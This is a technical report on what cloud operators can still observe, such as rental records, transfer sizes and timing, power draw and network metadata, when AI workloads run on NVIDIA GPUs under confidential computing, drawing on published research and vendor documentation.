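# What cloud operators can still see when GPU workloads run under confidential computing

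## What does confidential GPU computing hide from the operator?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a customer run a program on somebody else's computer while preventing the computer's owner from reading or altering the program or its data. Encryption has protected stored files and network traffic for decades, but processors compute on unencrypted data, so whoever controlled the machine could read that data in memory. Intel and AMD largely prevented this on ordinary server processors, and in 2023 NVIDIA extended the protection to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in artificial intelligence.

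Much of that computing takes place on rented machines. The two main kinds are training and inference. To train a model, many GPUs process a large body of data, often for weeks, and adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. In both cases, the party that rents the servers (the customer) has information to keep from the company that owns or runs them (the operator, or cloud provider), such as weights that were very expensive to train, hospital records, or what users typed. The operator still has to power the machines, connect them and bill for them, so it can see something about the job. How much it can see depends on how the hardware moves data.

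### Who controls what on a rented server

The operator of an ordinary cloud server controls the host, which here means the server's own operating system and its hypervisor. The hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, allocates their memory, and can read that memory at any time. If a customer renting a virtual machine needs a GPU, the operator can assign a whole one to it, which is called pass-through. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine then controls the GPU, and no other virtual machine shares it.

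A confidential virtual machine (CVM) prevents the hypervisor from reading its private memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. In both, the processor gives each CVM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller uses that key to encrypt the CVM's private memory. An administrator who tries to read a private page gets ciphertext or an error. The host still starts and stops the CVM, allocates its memory and processor time, and passes its traffic to disks and networks.

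Disks and network cards fit into this scheme easily because they only store or carry data. The CVM can encrypt everything before handing it over, and the device never needs the key. A GPU is harder because it has to compute on what it receives. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) points out that the customer's code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. The GPU therefore has to be protected too, and it needs a secure connection to the CVM across hardware that the operator controls.

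### From the CVM to the GPU and back

Suppose the customer runs a chatbot and a user's question has just arrived in the CVM. Sending it to the GPU requires keys that the CVM and the GPU agreed on earlier. When the CVM starts up, its driver and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a procedure by which two parties derive a shared secret that nobody can compute from the messages they exchange. The host can therefore relay those messages without learning the secret. Both ends then derive session keys from the secret. Gu and colleagues, who traced the process on an H100 GPU by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers, list 44 of them, with separate keys for each direction of travel and for different units of the GPU. According to NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hypervisor cannot reach these keys, and the system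 destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

A shared secret offers little protection if the other end is an impostor. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware provide signed evidence of which firmware, software and settings it is running. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, compares this evidence with the manufacturer's reference values and releases data and keys only if they match.

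The question is now in the CVM's private memory, which the GPU is not allowed to read. The driver therefore encrypts it with a session key and writes the ciphertext into a bounce buffer, a stretch of memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. The GPU's copy engine, the unit that moves data in and out, fetches the ciphertext over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. It checks that nobody has altered the message, decrypts it, and writes the plaintext into a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. The computing units process the question there as they would on an unprotected machine. The copy engine then encrypts the answer into a bounce buffer, and the driver decrypts it inside the CVM. Model weights, training data and the programs that run on the GPU should take the same route.

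Plaintext in GPU memory is safe from the host only because a hardware firewall blocks outside requests. The same firewall guards most of the GPU's control registers, small storage cells through which software reads and sets the device's state. Gu and colleagues tested the register protection by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100 in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it on. Nearly all the other reads in confidential mode returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what each of those 1,042 fields contains.

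The memory chips on an H100 hold plaintext. They sit in the same package as the processor, and anyone who opened the package to probe them would risk destroying it. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has its memory outside the package, so it also encrypts data moving between the GPU and its memory, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

An outsider can be mostly sure that customers' data take the encrypted route. NVIDIA publishes the source code of some of its drivers, so Gu and colleagues could trace the encryption in that code. They found that payloads were encrypted but some of the control information around them was still in plaintext. However, the relevant parts of CUDA, the software that moves customers' own data and launches their programs, are closed source. The researchers watched CUDA collect session keys, inferred the rest, and marked the security of that path as unknown.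 The GPU's protection also depends on the CVM's, since the CVM holds the keys and configures the GPU, and researchers have found a number of flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Content and metadata

This route is encrypted with AES-GCM using 256-bit keys. For each message, the cipher takes the key, the plaintext and an initialization vector, which is a number that must never repeat under that key, and produces a ciphertext and a short authentication tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that without the changing number, the same message would give the same ciphertext every time, and an observer could notice that a user had asked the same question twice. The tag lets the receiver detect alterations. Both ends also count messages, so an old one that the operator recorded and resent fails the check.

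Encryption does not hide the size of a message. AES-GCM produces one byte of ciphertext for each byte of plaintext, plus a tag that is usually 16 bytes. Suppose a chatbot splits a question into 500 tokens (word fragments) and stores each as a four-byte number. The plaintext and the ciphertext in the bounce buffer are then both 2,000 bytes long. A question with ten times as many tokens takes up ten times the space. Real serving software may make the size of a single question harder to infer by combining requests from many users into one transfer or rounding sizes up, but it does this for speed and does not guarantee secrecy.

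The operator can also see when a transfer happens, because the ciphertext has to be in shared memory before the GPU can fetch it. To hide message lengths, software would have to pad every message to a fixed size. To hide the timing, or whether a message exists at all, it would have to send a steady stream of dummy messages during idle periods. Both methods use extra bandwidth, and neither is part of AES-GCM.

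Confidential computing protects a workload's content but leaves some of its metadata visible to the operator. Content is the customer's code and data, which for an AI job include the weights, training data, prompts and answers. Metadata are other facts about the workload, such as its size, duration, power draw, and the volume and timing of its traffic. Some metadata, such as the length of a message, can still be seen after encryption. Other metadata are never encrypted. For example, the operator knows how many GPUs a CVM has because it assigned them, and it knows about power draw because it pays for the electricity.

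### One GPU, eight GPUs or a whole rack

When a model is too large for one GPU, it runs on several that constantly exchange data, mostly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct link between GPUs. Whether an intruder on that link would see unencrypted data depends on the hardware generation.

| Arrangement | GPUs in one protected environment | Link between processor and GPU | Link between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
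| Single GPU (Hopper, Blackwell) | 1 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | None |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | NVLink in plaintext |
| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | NVLink encrypted |
| Direct access (planned for Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted on the link, no bounce buffer | NVLink encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Up to 72 | Encrypted on the link | NVLink encrypted |

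Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, was NVIDIA's first to support confidential computing, initially with only one GPU per CVM. Protected PCIe, added later, gives a single CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switch chips that connect them. In this mode, traffic to the processor is encrypted but NVLink traffic is not, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. This exposes little to the host's software, because the switches are also assigned to the CVM. But someone who tapped the links inside the server could read or alter the intermediate results that the GPUs pass to one another. The customer must therefore trust the operator, and anyone else with physical access to the server, not to attempt this.

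The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, removes the exception. Its NVLink hardware has built-in encryption circuits that run at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

Direct access would remove the bounce buffer by combining two standards. Under the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), the CVM verifies the GPU and then allows it to read and write private memory. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the packets on the PCIe link in hardware. Data would no longer pass through memory that the host can read, so the operator could not measure traffic simply by using software to count ciphertext bytes in a shared buffer. It would need equipment to monitor the link, or whatever traffic totals the processor and switches still report. The packets would still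 occupy the link for as long as they took to cross it.

Jobs that span several servers also send data over the operator's network cables and switches. In August 2025 NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU, as incompatible with confidential mode. Under that restriction, a training run on many servers has to move its data out through the CVM and encrypt it again before sending it between servers.

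### What NVIDIA promises

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the design aims to prevent the host from reading or altering the code and data in the virtual machine. It also aims to prevent attackers from extracting them with devices clipped onto PCIe or the processor's memory bus. The threats in scope are software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, replay of old data, and rollback of software to an older version.

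Gu and colleagues describe how strong an attacker this implies. The attacker may control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. They may also flash new firmware onto the GPU, reach it through the baseboard management controller (a small separate computer on the server board that the operator uses to manage the hardware), move it from one CVM to another or pull it out of its slot. The operator's own staff have roughly these powers, and the design is supposed to keep content safe even if an attacker uses all of them.

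NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, and denial of service. An operator can always cut the network or the power, and encryption can't prevent that.

Neither list mentions traffic analysis, which means inferring information from the length and timing of encrypted messages. The closest passage covers side channels, which are indirect ways to learn what a device is doing. NVIDIA closes some of them by disabling the GPU's detailed performance counters in full confidential mode and limiting what the management controller can read. The company evidently considers some metadata dangerous, but it makes no comparable provision for the size and timing of transfers, and an operator can count the encrypted bytes in a bounce buffer without violating any guarantee in the white paper.

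### What is in use in late 2026

NVIDIA has tended to describe features before its software supports them. The white paper of August 2025 presents Blackwell's multi-GPU mode as available, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allow only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. The mode has since become available, and a user in the forum thread on NVLink encryption confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver version 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of validated hardware for confidential containers, includes the B200 in single-GPU and multi-GPU configurations, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the following version add the B300.

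Direct access has been slower to arrive. Gu and colleagues, relying on NVIDIA's notes for driver 590, write that Hopper and Blackwell still send everything through bounce buffers, which they call staging buffers. Linux first supported encrypted PCIe links in kernel version 6.19, in February 2026. Most Hopper and Blackwell servers probably still normally use bounce buffers.

Customers have little reason to leave confidential computing off for the sake of speed. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, on B300 GPUs with the feature on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on load and prompt length. These are the vendor's figures for a tuned system, and they cover only inference.

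A bigger obstacle is that some of the most important machines may lack confidential computing. NVIDIA's rack-scale GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace processor instead of an Intel or AMD one. In a comparison of Grace with its successor Vera, NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, this is because NVIDIA locked down the Grace design before Arm, whose processor architecture it uses, fully ratified its standard for confidential computing.

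It seems more likely than not that Grace-Blackwell racks cannot run a full CVM with protected GPUs, since NVIDIA's list of validated platforms names only AMD and Intel processors. There is some evidence against this. In another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, somebody asked whether the lack of support in the GB10, a small Grace-Blackwell chip, extended to the GB200, and was told it was specific to the GB10. By NVIDIA's own account, Blackwell racks underpin many of today's largest AI deployments.

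NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to fix this. The rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes it as one protected environment that encrypts the links between CPUs, between GPUs, and between CPUs and GPUs, and uses TDISP and IDE for other devices. NVIDIA now says the rack is in full production. It is less clear how soon cloud customers will be able to rent one with every link encrypted, given how long the equivalent Blackwell features took to arrive.

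Other makers' accelerators have had less scrutiny of this kind. Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's system the first commercial one for GPUs. They also cite research designs that build confidential computing into two other kinds of AI chip, intelligence processing units and neural processing units, whose hardware researchers generally have more freedom to change.

NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, as Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported. It is for developers of frontier models who want to use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. NVIDIA sells it alongside CVMs and confidential containers, and says that the customer operates and verifies the environment, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. The server doesn't run the operator's hypervisor, so the operator presumably loses its view from the host, including the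 bounce buffers, but keeps what it can measure from outside the machine, such as power and network traffic.

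## Which signals can the operator still read?

The operator of an encrypted GPU server can still gather information from its rental records, the host, the PCIe link, the BMC, the power supply, and the network and storage outside the server. Confidential computing prevents the host from reading most of what it otherwise could inside the virtual machine and the GPU, but it hardly affects the rental records or anything the operator measures outside the server. On many ordinary virtual machines, the operator already cannot get some of the most useful readings, such as how busy a GPU is, for a reason unrelated to encryption.

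### Rental and scheduling records

The operator knows which account is renting GPUs, which model, how many, and for how long. It needs these facts to send a bill, and confidential computing does not hide them.

Many operators also use Kubernetes, a program that decides which server in a cluster runs each job. According to *Early Access*, NVIDIA's guide to a preview of its confidential containers, NVIDIA's software finds the GPUs on each server, reports them to Kubernetes, and allocates them when a customer's job starts. It also labels servers that support confidential computing. An operator that runs the cluster therefore has a record of where each job ran, how many GPUs it received, and whether it ran in a confidential environment.

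That record counts whole GPUs. On an ordinary server, the operator can use features called MIG and vGPU to divide one GPU among several virtual machines. Confidential mode supports neither, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, and all the GPUs on a server must be in that mode at the same time.

The "allocation size" of a job can mean three different things:

- **GPUs rented.** The rental record gives the number.
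- **Host memory assigned to the CVM.** The hypervisor sets this memory aside, so the operator knows the amount. Gu and colleagues, for example, gave each of their test CVMs 64 GB.
- **GPU memory used by the job.** The operator knows the capacity of the GPU, but it has no direct reading of how much the job is using.

GPU memory use is the most informative signal of a model's size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB and one with 35 billion takes up about 70 GB. Either fits on a single 80 GB H100, so the rental record could be the same for both.

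### Why the host cannot ask the GPU

Software normally gets a GPU's utilization and memory use from the driver. Under pass-through, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. The host has only a placeholder driver, which reserves the GPU and hides it from the host's operating system. NVIDIA (2025) tells operators not to install the real driver on the host, because it could take control of the GPU and make it unavailable to the virtual machine.

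Even without encryption, a Google Cloud customer who wants charts of GPU utilisation and memory use installs the Ops Agent inside the virtual machine, where it needs the GPU driver to work. The agent can report these figures for each GPU and each process, and with an add-on it also reports traffic over PCIe and NVLink. The readings appear in Google's monitoring service, so the operator can have them if the customer chooses to send them.

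NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes follows the same division. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes an example cluster in which a server for ordinary containers receives the GPU driver and DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring tool. The components NVIDIA lists for a confidential server find the GPUs, set their mode and pass them through, but none of them monitors what the GPUs are doing.

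The customer can still read the GPU's power draw, temperature, memory use and utilisation from inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* (Hailu, 2026) shows the output of NVIDIA's standard status tool inside a CVM with an H100. The idle GPU was drawing 67 of a possible 700 watts at 30°C, with 145 of its 81,559 mebibytes of memory in use and utilisation at 0%.

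### What encryption takes away from the host

On an ordinary server, an operator that cannot query the driver can use the hypervisor to search the virtual machine's memory for the driver's own records. It can also read the GPU's registers and memory directly from the host over PCIe. Confidential computing blocks both methods, although a small number of registers remain readable.

In the H100 register scan by Gu and colleagues, 1,042 fields, or 0.02% of the total, still returned a value in confidential mode. Most of the other fields returned an error code when the mode was off, but 99.78% of all fields returned zero when it was on. An operator can learn little from a zero, because an unused address looks the same as a protected one.

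The host can still read at least one register that changes while the GPU works. It holds a pointer that moves forward each time the GPU reports a memory fault, such as an attempt to use an invalid address. Gu and colleagues considered the risk low because faults are rare. Their scan counted readable fields but did not test whether the other values change with the workload. An operator could test this by repeating the scan while the GPU is idle, training a model and running inference. If a few of the 1,042 fields tracked activity, the host would have a signal that NVIDIA has not documented.

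The host runs the CVM, so the operator can see when the CVM starts and stops and how much processor time it uses. The operator can also tell that confidential mode is on because, as NVIDIA explains, the host issues the commands that switch it. A user's log in the forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* shows a host tool identifying the GPU as an H100 and warning that confidential mode was active.

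The operator can probably also work out which version of the GPU driver the customer is running. While the GPU starts up, the driver places firmware for one of the GPU's internal processors in memory that the host can read. NVIDIA signs this firmware and usually ships it with a particular driver release, so the operator could compare it with the copies in published drivers. Gu and colleagues describe the loading process but do not try this comparison.

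When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends the GPU commands to overwrite the old contents with zeros. Gu and colleagues found that the host can read these commands because the driver signs them but does not encrypt them. The driver splits a large block into chunks and signs a command for each one. An operator could perhaps add up the chunks to estimate how much memory the job had been holding, although the researchers did not try this. The total might not reveal much about the model, because AI software often reserves a large share of GPU memory at the start and keeps it until the job ends, even if it does not need it all.

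The CPU has performance counters too, and NVIDIA's protections do not cover them. Gu and colleagues cite one attack on AMD's SEV-SNP and one on Intel's TDX that used such counters to extract information from a protected virtual machine. Both attacks exploited security flaws, some of which firmware updates can fix, so they are not a routine source of information for an operator.

### The PCIe link

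A bus analyser is a common engineering tool that sits between a processor and an add-on card and records everything that passes. On the PCIe link of an ordinary server, it would capture the customer's data in plaintext, but in confidential mode it captures ciphertext and the size and timing of each transfer. The operator would have little reason to buy one unless the server used direct access, because the host can already see the same ciphertext in the bounce buffers.

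The operator can also read some control information. The driver and the GPU exchange commands through queues in shared memory, and the message headers are in plaintext. Gu and colleagues dumped that memory from the hypervisor and could read the sequence numbers, the positions in each queue and the number of parts in a message. They write that the number of parts can reveal which type of command the driver sent.

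The operator can see less of NVLink traffic, even in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, which leaves it unencrypted. Hailu installs the switch-management software inside the CVM, so the host presumably loses the switches' traffic counts.

### Performance counters

NVIDIA disables all of the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because they would give an operator far more information than the rental record does. The counters can measure how heavily a job uses particular computing units and how much data it moves, and an observer might recognise the kind of work from those measurements.

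This affects the customer too. NVIDIA notes that confidential mode blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which programmers use to find out why code is slow. The Google add-on's more detailed readings, including PCIe and NVLink traffic, also come from hardware counters on the GPU, so they are probably unavailable inside the CVM as well. A customer willing to share these readings with the operator might have none to send.

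NVIDIA offers a development mode, CC-DevTools, that turns the counters back on. Programs follow the same encrypted paths as in full confidential mode, but some security protections are off. The host controls the mode, so an operator could start a customer's GPU this way. But attestation identifies a GPU in development mode, and NVIDIA says the check will fail, so the operator could not hide this from a customer who runs the check and heeds the result.

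### The BMC and the question of GPU power

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the BMC has its own network connection and normally gives technicians access to a virtual screen and keyboard, the power switch, and information about the attached devices, including GPU temperatures and performance counters.

In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every management path that could reach the customer's data. It limits the remaining paths to what the white paper calls an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection.

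NVIDIA doesn't define "card health", and it's unclear from its published documents whether the term includes each GPU's power draw and temperature. This matters because a separate power reading for each GPU would be one of the operator's best remaining signals.

BMCs can take these readings in general. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how the company's power management software uses the BMC to monitor and limit the power used by whole servers and by their GPUs, processors and memory. It supports systems with H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, among others. OpenBMC, an open-source software project for these controllers, has code for NVIDIA GPU sensors that measure energy, power, temperature and voltage. Google's *gb200nvl gpu chassis*, a configuration file for GB200 servers, includes temperature sensors for the GPU and its memory. But none of these sources describes what happens in confidential mode,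 and the GB200 may not support the mode.

Power and temperature readings probably remain available in confidential mode. Operators need them to cool their servers and spot failing hardware. In August 2025 NVIDIA published several pages of limitations and known problems for confidential mode, including details as minor as a limit on the number of video decoding sessions. The list does not include the loss of power or temperature readings, which data centre staff would quickly notice.

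However, the GPU might withhold power readings in confidential mode, or report them less often or less precisely. NVIDIA presents the restriction on the BMC as a defence against side channels, and power measurements are a well-known side channel. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides, includes a diagram that labels the management path "Limited Access" and gives resetting the GPU as its example. Anyone with BMC access to an H100 could settle most of this in a few minutes by reading the sensors with confidential mode off and then on.

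### Power measured outside the GPU

The operator can still get some power readings without relying on the GPU. NVIDIA's restriction applies to what the GPU reports, so it should not stop the BMC from reading the server's own power supplies. The operator can also put meters on the cables that feed a server or a rack, and confidential computing cannot hide electricity use from those meters.

These meters do not need to be very sensitive. Eight H100s that each draw 67 watts when idle, as in Hailu's example, use about 540 watts together, and at their 700-watt limit they would use 5,600 watts. The server's processors, memory and fans add to the total, but a change of around five kilowatts would still be obvious.

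An outside meter cannot separate the power use of customers who share a server. A customer who rents all eight GPUs accounts for nearly all of the server's power draw. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release also allows several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. The meter then shows only the combined power use of as many as eight customers. To tell them apart, the operator would need readings from each GPU or from the circuits that feed it.

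### The network and storage

The operator can read any unencrypted data that a CVM sends to a network or a disk, because confidential computing does not by itself encrypt that data. Gu and colleagues explain that the customer's software usually does so, with TLS for network connections and LUKS for disks.

Many customers of ordinary virtual machines use the same encryption. A confidential virtual machine also keeps the encryption keys out of the hypervisor's reach, but the operator can still see much the same information by monitoring traffic on the cables.

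The operator can still see the addresses at both ends of a network connection, the size of the packets and the time they were sent. TLS hides the contents of a message but leaves the addresses readable, because switches and routers need them to deliver it. During attestation, for example, the customer's software may contact an NVIDIA service to check that the GPU's certificates are still valid, and the operator's network can record that connection. A customer can hide the final destination by sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another machine, but the operator still sees the tunnel and how much data goes through it.

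The operator can also see traffic between servers that work on the same job. Switches can count this traffic whether or not the host handles it. Their records would show which of a customer's servers exchange data, and how much.

The operator can see when the CVM reads from or writes to storage and how much data it moves. If the operator provides the virtual disk, it can also see which blocks change. LUKS encrypts the contents of each block but not its address, which the storage system uses to place the data. For example, the operator could see large writes at regular intervals but could not read what the customer had saved.

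### Inventory of signals

In the table, "documented" means a manufacturer or researcher describes the behaviour. "Measured" means researchers observed it on a GPU in confidential mode. "Inferred" means it follows from how the equipment works.

| Signal | Where the operator would read it | Status in confidential mode | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs and the servers they are in | Rental and scheduling records | Visible | Documented |
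| Length of the rental | Rental records | Visible | Inferred |
| Whether confidential mode is on | Host | Visible | Documented |
| Host memory assigned to the CVM | Host | Visible | Documented |
| Processor time used by the CVM | Host | Visible | Inferred |
| GPU driver version | Firmware in shared memory | Probably visible | Inferred |
| GPU utilisation and memory in use | Driver inside the CVM | Hidden by pass-through, unless the customer shares it | Documented |
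| Amount of GPU memory freed | Overwrite commands in shared memory | Possibly visible | Inferred |
| Contents of GPU memory | Host, over PCIe | Blocked | Documented |
| GPU registers | Host, over PCIe | 1,042 fields return values on an H100 | Measured |
| Headers of driver commands | Shared memory | Visible | Measured |
| Size and timing of encrypted data transfers | Shared memory or PCIe analyser | Visible | Inferred |
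| NVLink traffic in Hopper's eight-GPU mode | Switch chips | Probably hidden from the host | Inferred |
| GPU performance counters | GPU | Disabled, including for the customer | Documented |
| Power and temperature of each GPU | BMC | Unsettled, probably visible | Inferred |
| Power draw of a server or rack | Power supplies and outside meters | Visible | Inferred |
| Network addresses, traffic volume and timing | Host, network cards and switches | Visible, though a tunnel can hide the final address | Inferred |
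| Volume and timing of disk reads and writes | Host and storage system | Visible | Inferred |

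## What do encrypted transfers between processor and GPU give away?

An operator that monitors the link between the processor and the GPU can learn roughly how much data a customer moves and when, but cannot read the data. That is usually enough to notice a customer loading a large model. It is much less clear that the link alone would show whether the customer then trains the model or serves it to users.

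The most detailed evidence about this link comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Besides scanning the GPU's registers, they traced how data moves between a CVM and an H100.

### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

The researchers used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, and passed one GPU through to a CVM. They tested two such CVMs, one with version 550 of NVIDIA's driver and one with version 570. They instrumented the driver and intercepted calls to the encryption library.

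They found that data takes six different paths, each with its own format and protection.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Instructions to the GPU's control processor, and its replies | Message headers and queue positions |
| Driver memory transfers | Small blocks of data that the driver reads or writes | Possibly the rough size, from the duration |
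| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each report |
| Unified memory | Data that the driver moves automatically between processor and GPU memory | The queue and completion signals used for set-up |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | The customer's own data and programs | Undetermined |

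The researchers intercepted the driver's commands inside the CVM and matched them to NVIDIA's list of 1,588 command types. The host sees only the commands' headers, but these show when the driver is active. The headers probably reveal more about when a program starts and ends than about what it does in between, because CUDA uses this part of the driver mainly to set up a session, obtain keys and free memory.

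The researchers logged all of the driver's memory transfers from the start of a CVM to its shutdown. There were 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes), ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed time needed to send the command outweighed the time needed to move the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers warn that a host watching the command queue could use this difference to infer the size of a transfer.

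This leak seems minor. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been the largest size, they would have totaled only 18 MB, a tiny fraction of a large model's size. They also probably carried the driver's housekeeping data, since the customer's data takes the CUDA path. The researchers did not show that a host could measure the durations precisely enough from outside the CVM.

Unified memory lets a program treat the processor's memory and the GPU's memory as one. The driver sets this up by opening 16 protected channels through a queue that the host can read. It then sends the encrypted work through those channels, so the host sees mostly ciphertext after the set-up.

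When the GPU scrubs memory, the host can read the erase commands and see a signal each time the GPU finishes a chunk. An operator could therefore tell when a customer's program frees a large amount of memory, for example because it has ended or is about to load a different model.

Older NVIDIA drivers signed the scrubbing commands with a key that they also used for other work. Newer drivers have two keys just for scrubbing, one for signing and one for encryption, but do not yet use the encryption key. Gu and colleagues speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use it to hide the commands. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed headers and disguising the timing.

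Their results come from one GPU model, with a single GPU in each CVM and particular driver versions. They could not test direct access because their system did not support it.

### The customer's own data

The CUDA path matters most, since it carries the weights, training data and prompts. Gu and colleagues could not determine how well it is protected because CUDA's code is closed, but a later experiment provides some evidence. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to a CVM and counted the calls to the decryption routine. The 17,505 calls covered 8.44 GiB in total. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing.

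CUDA seems to encrypt bulk data and split it into pieces of about 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffers. An operator that counted full buffers could probably estimate the size of a large transfer to within a megabyte.

A copy's duration also reveals its size, but only if the copy is fairly large. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid report, a 4 KB copy takes about 32 microseconds and a 64 KB copy about 35, so an observer could hardly tell them apart by timing. A 1 MB copy takes about 145 microseconds and a 64 MB copy about 7 milliseconds.

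It is still unclear whether the host can see each time the customer's program launches a computation on the GPU. Seeing this would tell the host a lot, because generating one token can take well over a hundred launches. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. They attribute the delay to the encrypted command queue between the driver and the GPU's control processor. If they are right, every launch might leave a readable header in that queue.

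Two other findings count against this. Gu and colleagues found that CUDA handles launches itself, without going through the part of the driver that uses the queue. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that launching computations one by one slowed their test about equally with confidential mode on and off. Launches probably take another route. A count of queue entries while a model is running would settle the question, but none of the three papers reports one.

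### How visible is a model load?

By the author's own calculation, loading a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) at two bytes each would transfer 140 GB. The encrypted path to an H100 reportedly ran at about 4 GB per second in 2023, so the load would take about 35 seconds. One H100 holds only 80 GB, so the customer would need at least two, and loading them in parallel could halve the time.

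The path has since become faster. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-cloud company Phala, measured it in 2026 on a B300 and, for comparison, an older H200. Their B300 figures come from single runs. The table applies the published speeds to the same 140 GB.

| Hardware | Speed into the GPU | Time to move 140 GB | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023 | About 4 GB/s | 35 seconds | Reported in 2023 |
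| H200, one process | 10.0 GB/s | 14 seconds | Yin and Wang |
| B200, one process | 9.6 GB/s | 15 seconds | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, one process | 11.3 GB/s | 12 seconds | Yin and Wang |
| B300, several processes | 34.2 GB/s | 4 seconds | Yin and Wang |

With confidential mode off, the B300 received 55.5 GB per second. The encrypted path is still about five times slower for a single process. It is hardly faster on a B300 than on an H200, so most of the improvement since 2023 probably came from faster processors and better software, not from the new GPUs. The speeds also vary between tests, and Asad and Grunseid do not explain why they report 3.5 GB per second elsewhere in their paper.

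Loading a real model can take much longer than these figures suggest. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, into a B300 in confidential mode. The standard loading software took 287 seconds. Their own version, which prepares several encrypted sessions in advance and uses them in parallel, took 8.4 seconds. An operator who inferred the model's size from the loading time could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 30. Counting the bytes transferred would give a much more accurate estimate.

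Even an exact byte count does not reveal the number of parameters, because developers store parameters at different levels of precision. GPT-OSS-120B uses only about half a byte per parameter. At two bytes each, the same 59 GiB would hold about 32 billion parameters. Among smaller models, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists one with 7 billion parameters that takes up 27 GB and another with 8 billion that takes up 16 GB.

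### What inference looks like

An inference service normally loads its weights once and keeps them in the GPU's memory. After that, the link carries little more than prompts, control data and the generated text.

This traffic can be very small. Yin and Wang ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300, using vLLM, a popular program for running language models, to serve 128 requests at a time. At each step, which took about 27 milliseconds, the GPU generated one new token for every request. Before the step, vLLM sent the GPU six small pieces of control data. Afterwards, with its default scheduling turned off, it copied back about 512 bytes of results, or four bytes per request. The results came to roughly 19 KB per second, while the link can carry about half a million times as much.

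An operator that could measure the encrypted transfers between processor and GPU might see how fast the service generates text and how many requests it is handling. However, the size of the transfers would be misleading if the software padded its batches to a standard length.

Confidential mode may make this rhythm easier to see. On an ordinary GPU, vLLM saves time by copying the results of one step while it prepares the next. In confidential mode, copies within one process run one at a time. Yin and Wang found that sixteen parallel streams of tiny copies were no faster than one. When they turned off vLLM's overlapping of work, its speed rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. A service tuned this way finishes each step with a single small copy before starting the next, which should produce a regular pulse on the link.

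Some inference services also move a lot of data after the initial load. A language model stores intermediate results for each conversation in a KV cache. If the GPU runs short of memory, the software can move part of this cache to the processor's memory and bring it back when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the service restored 1.1 GiB per request.

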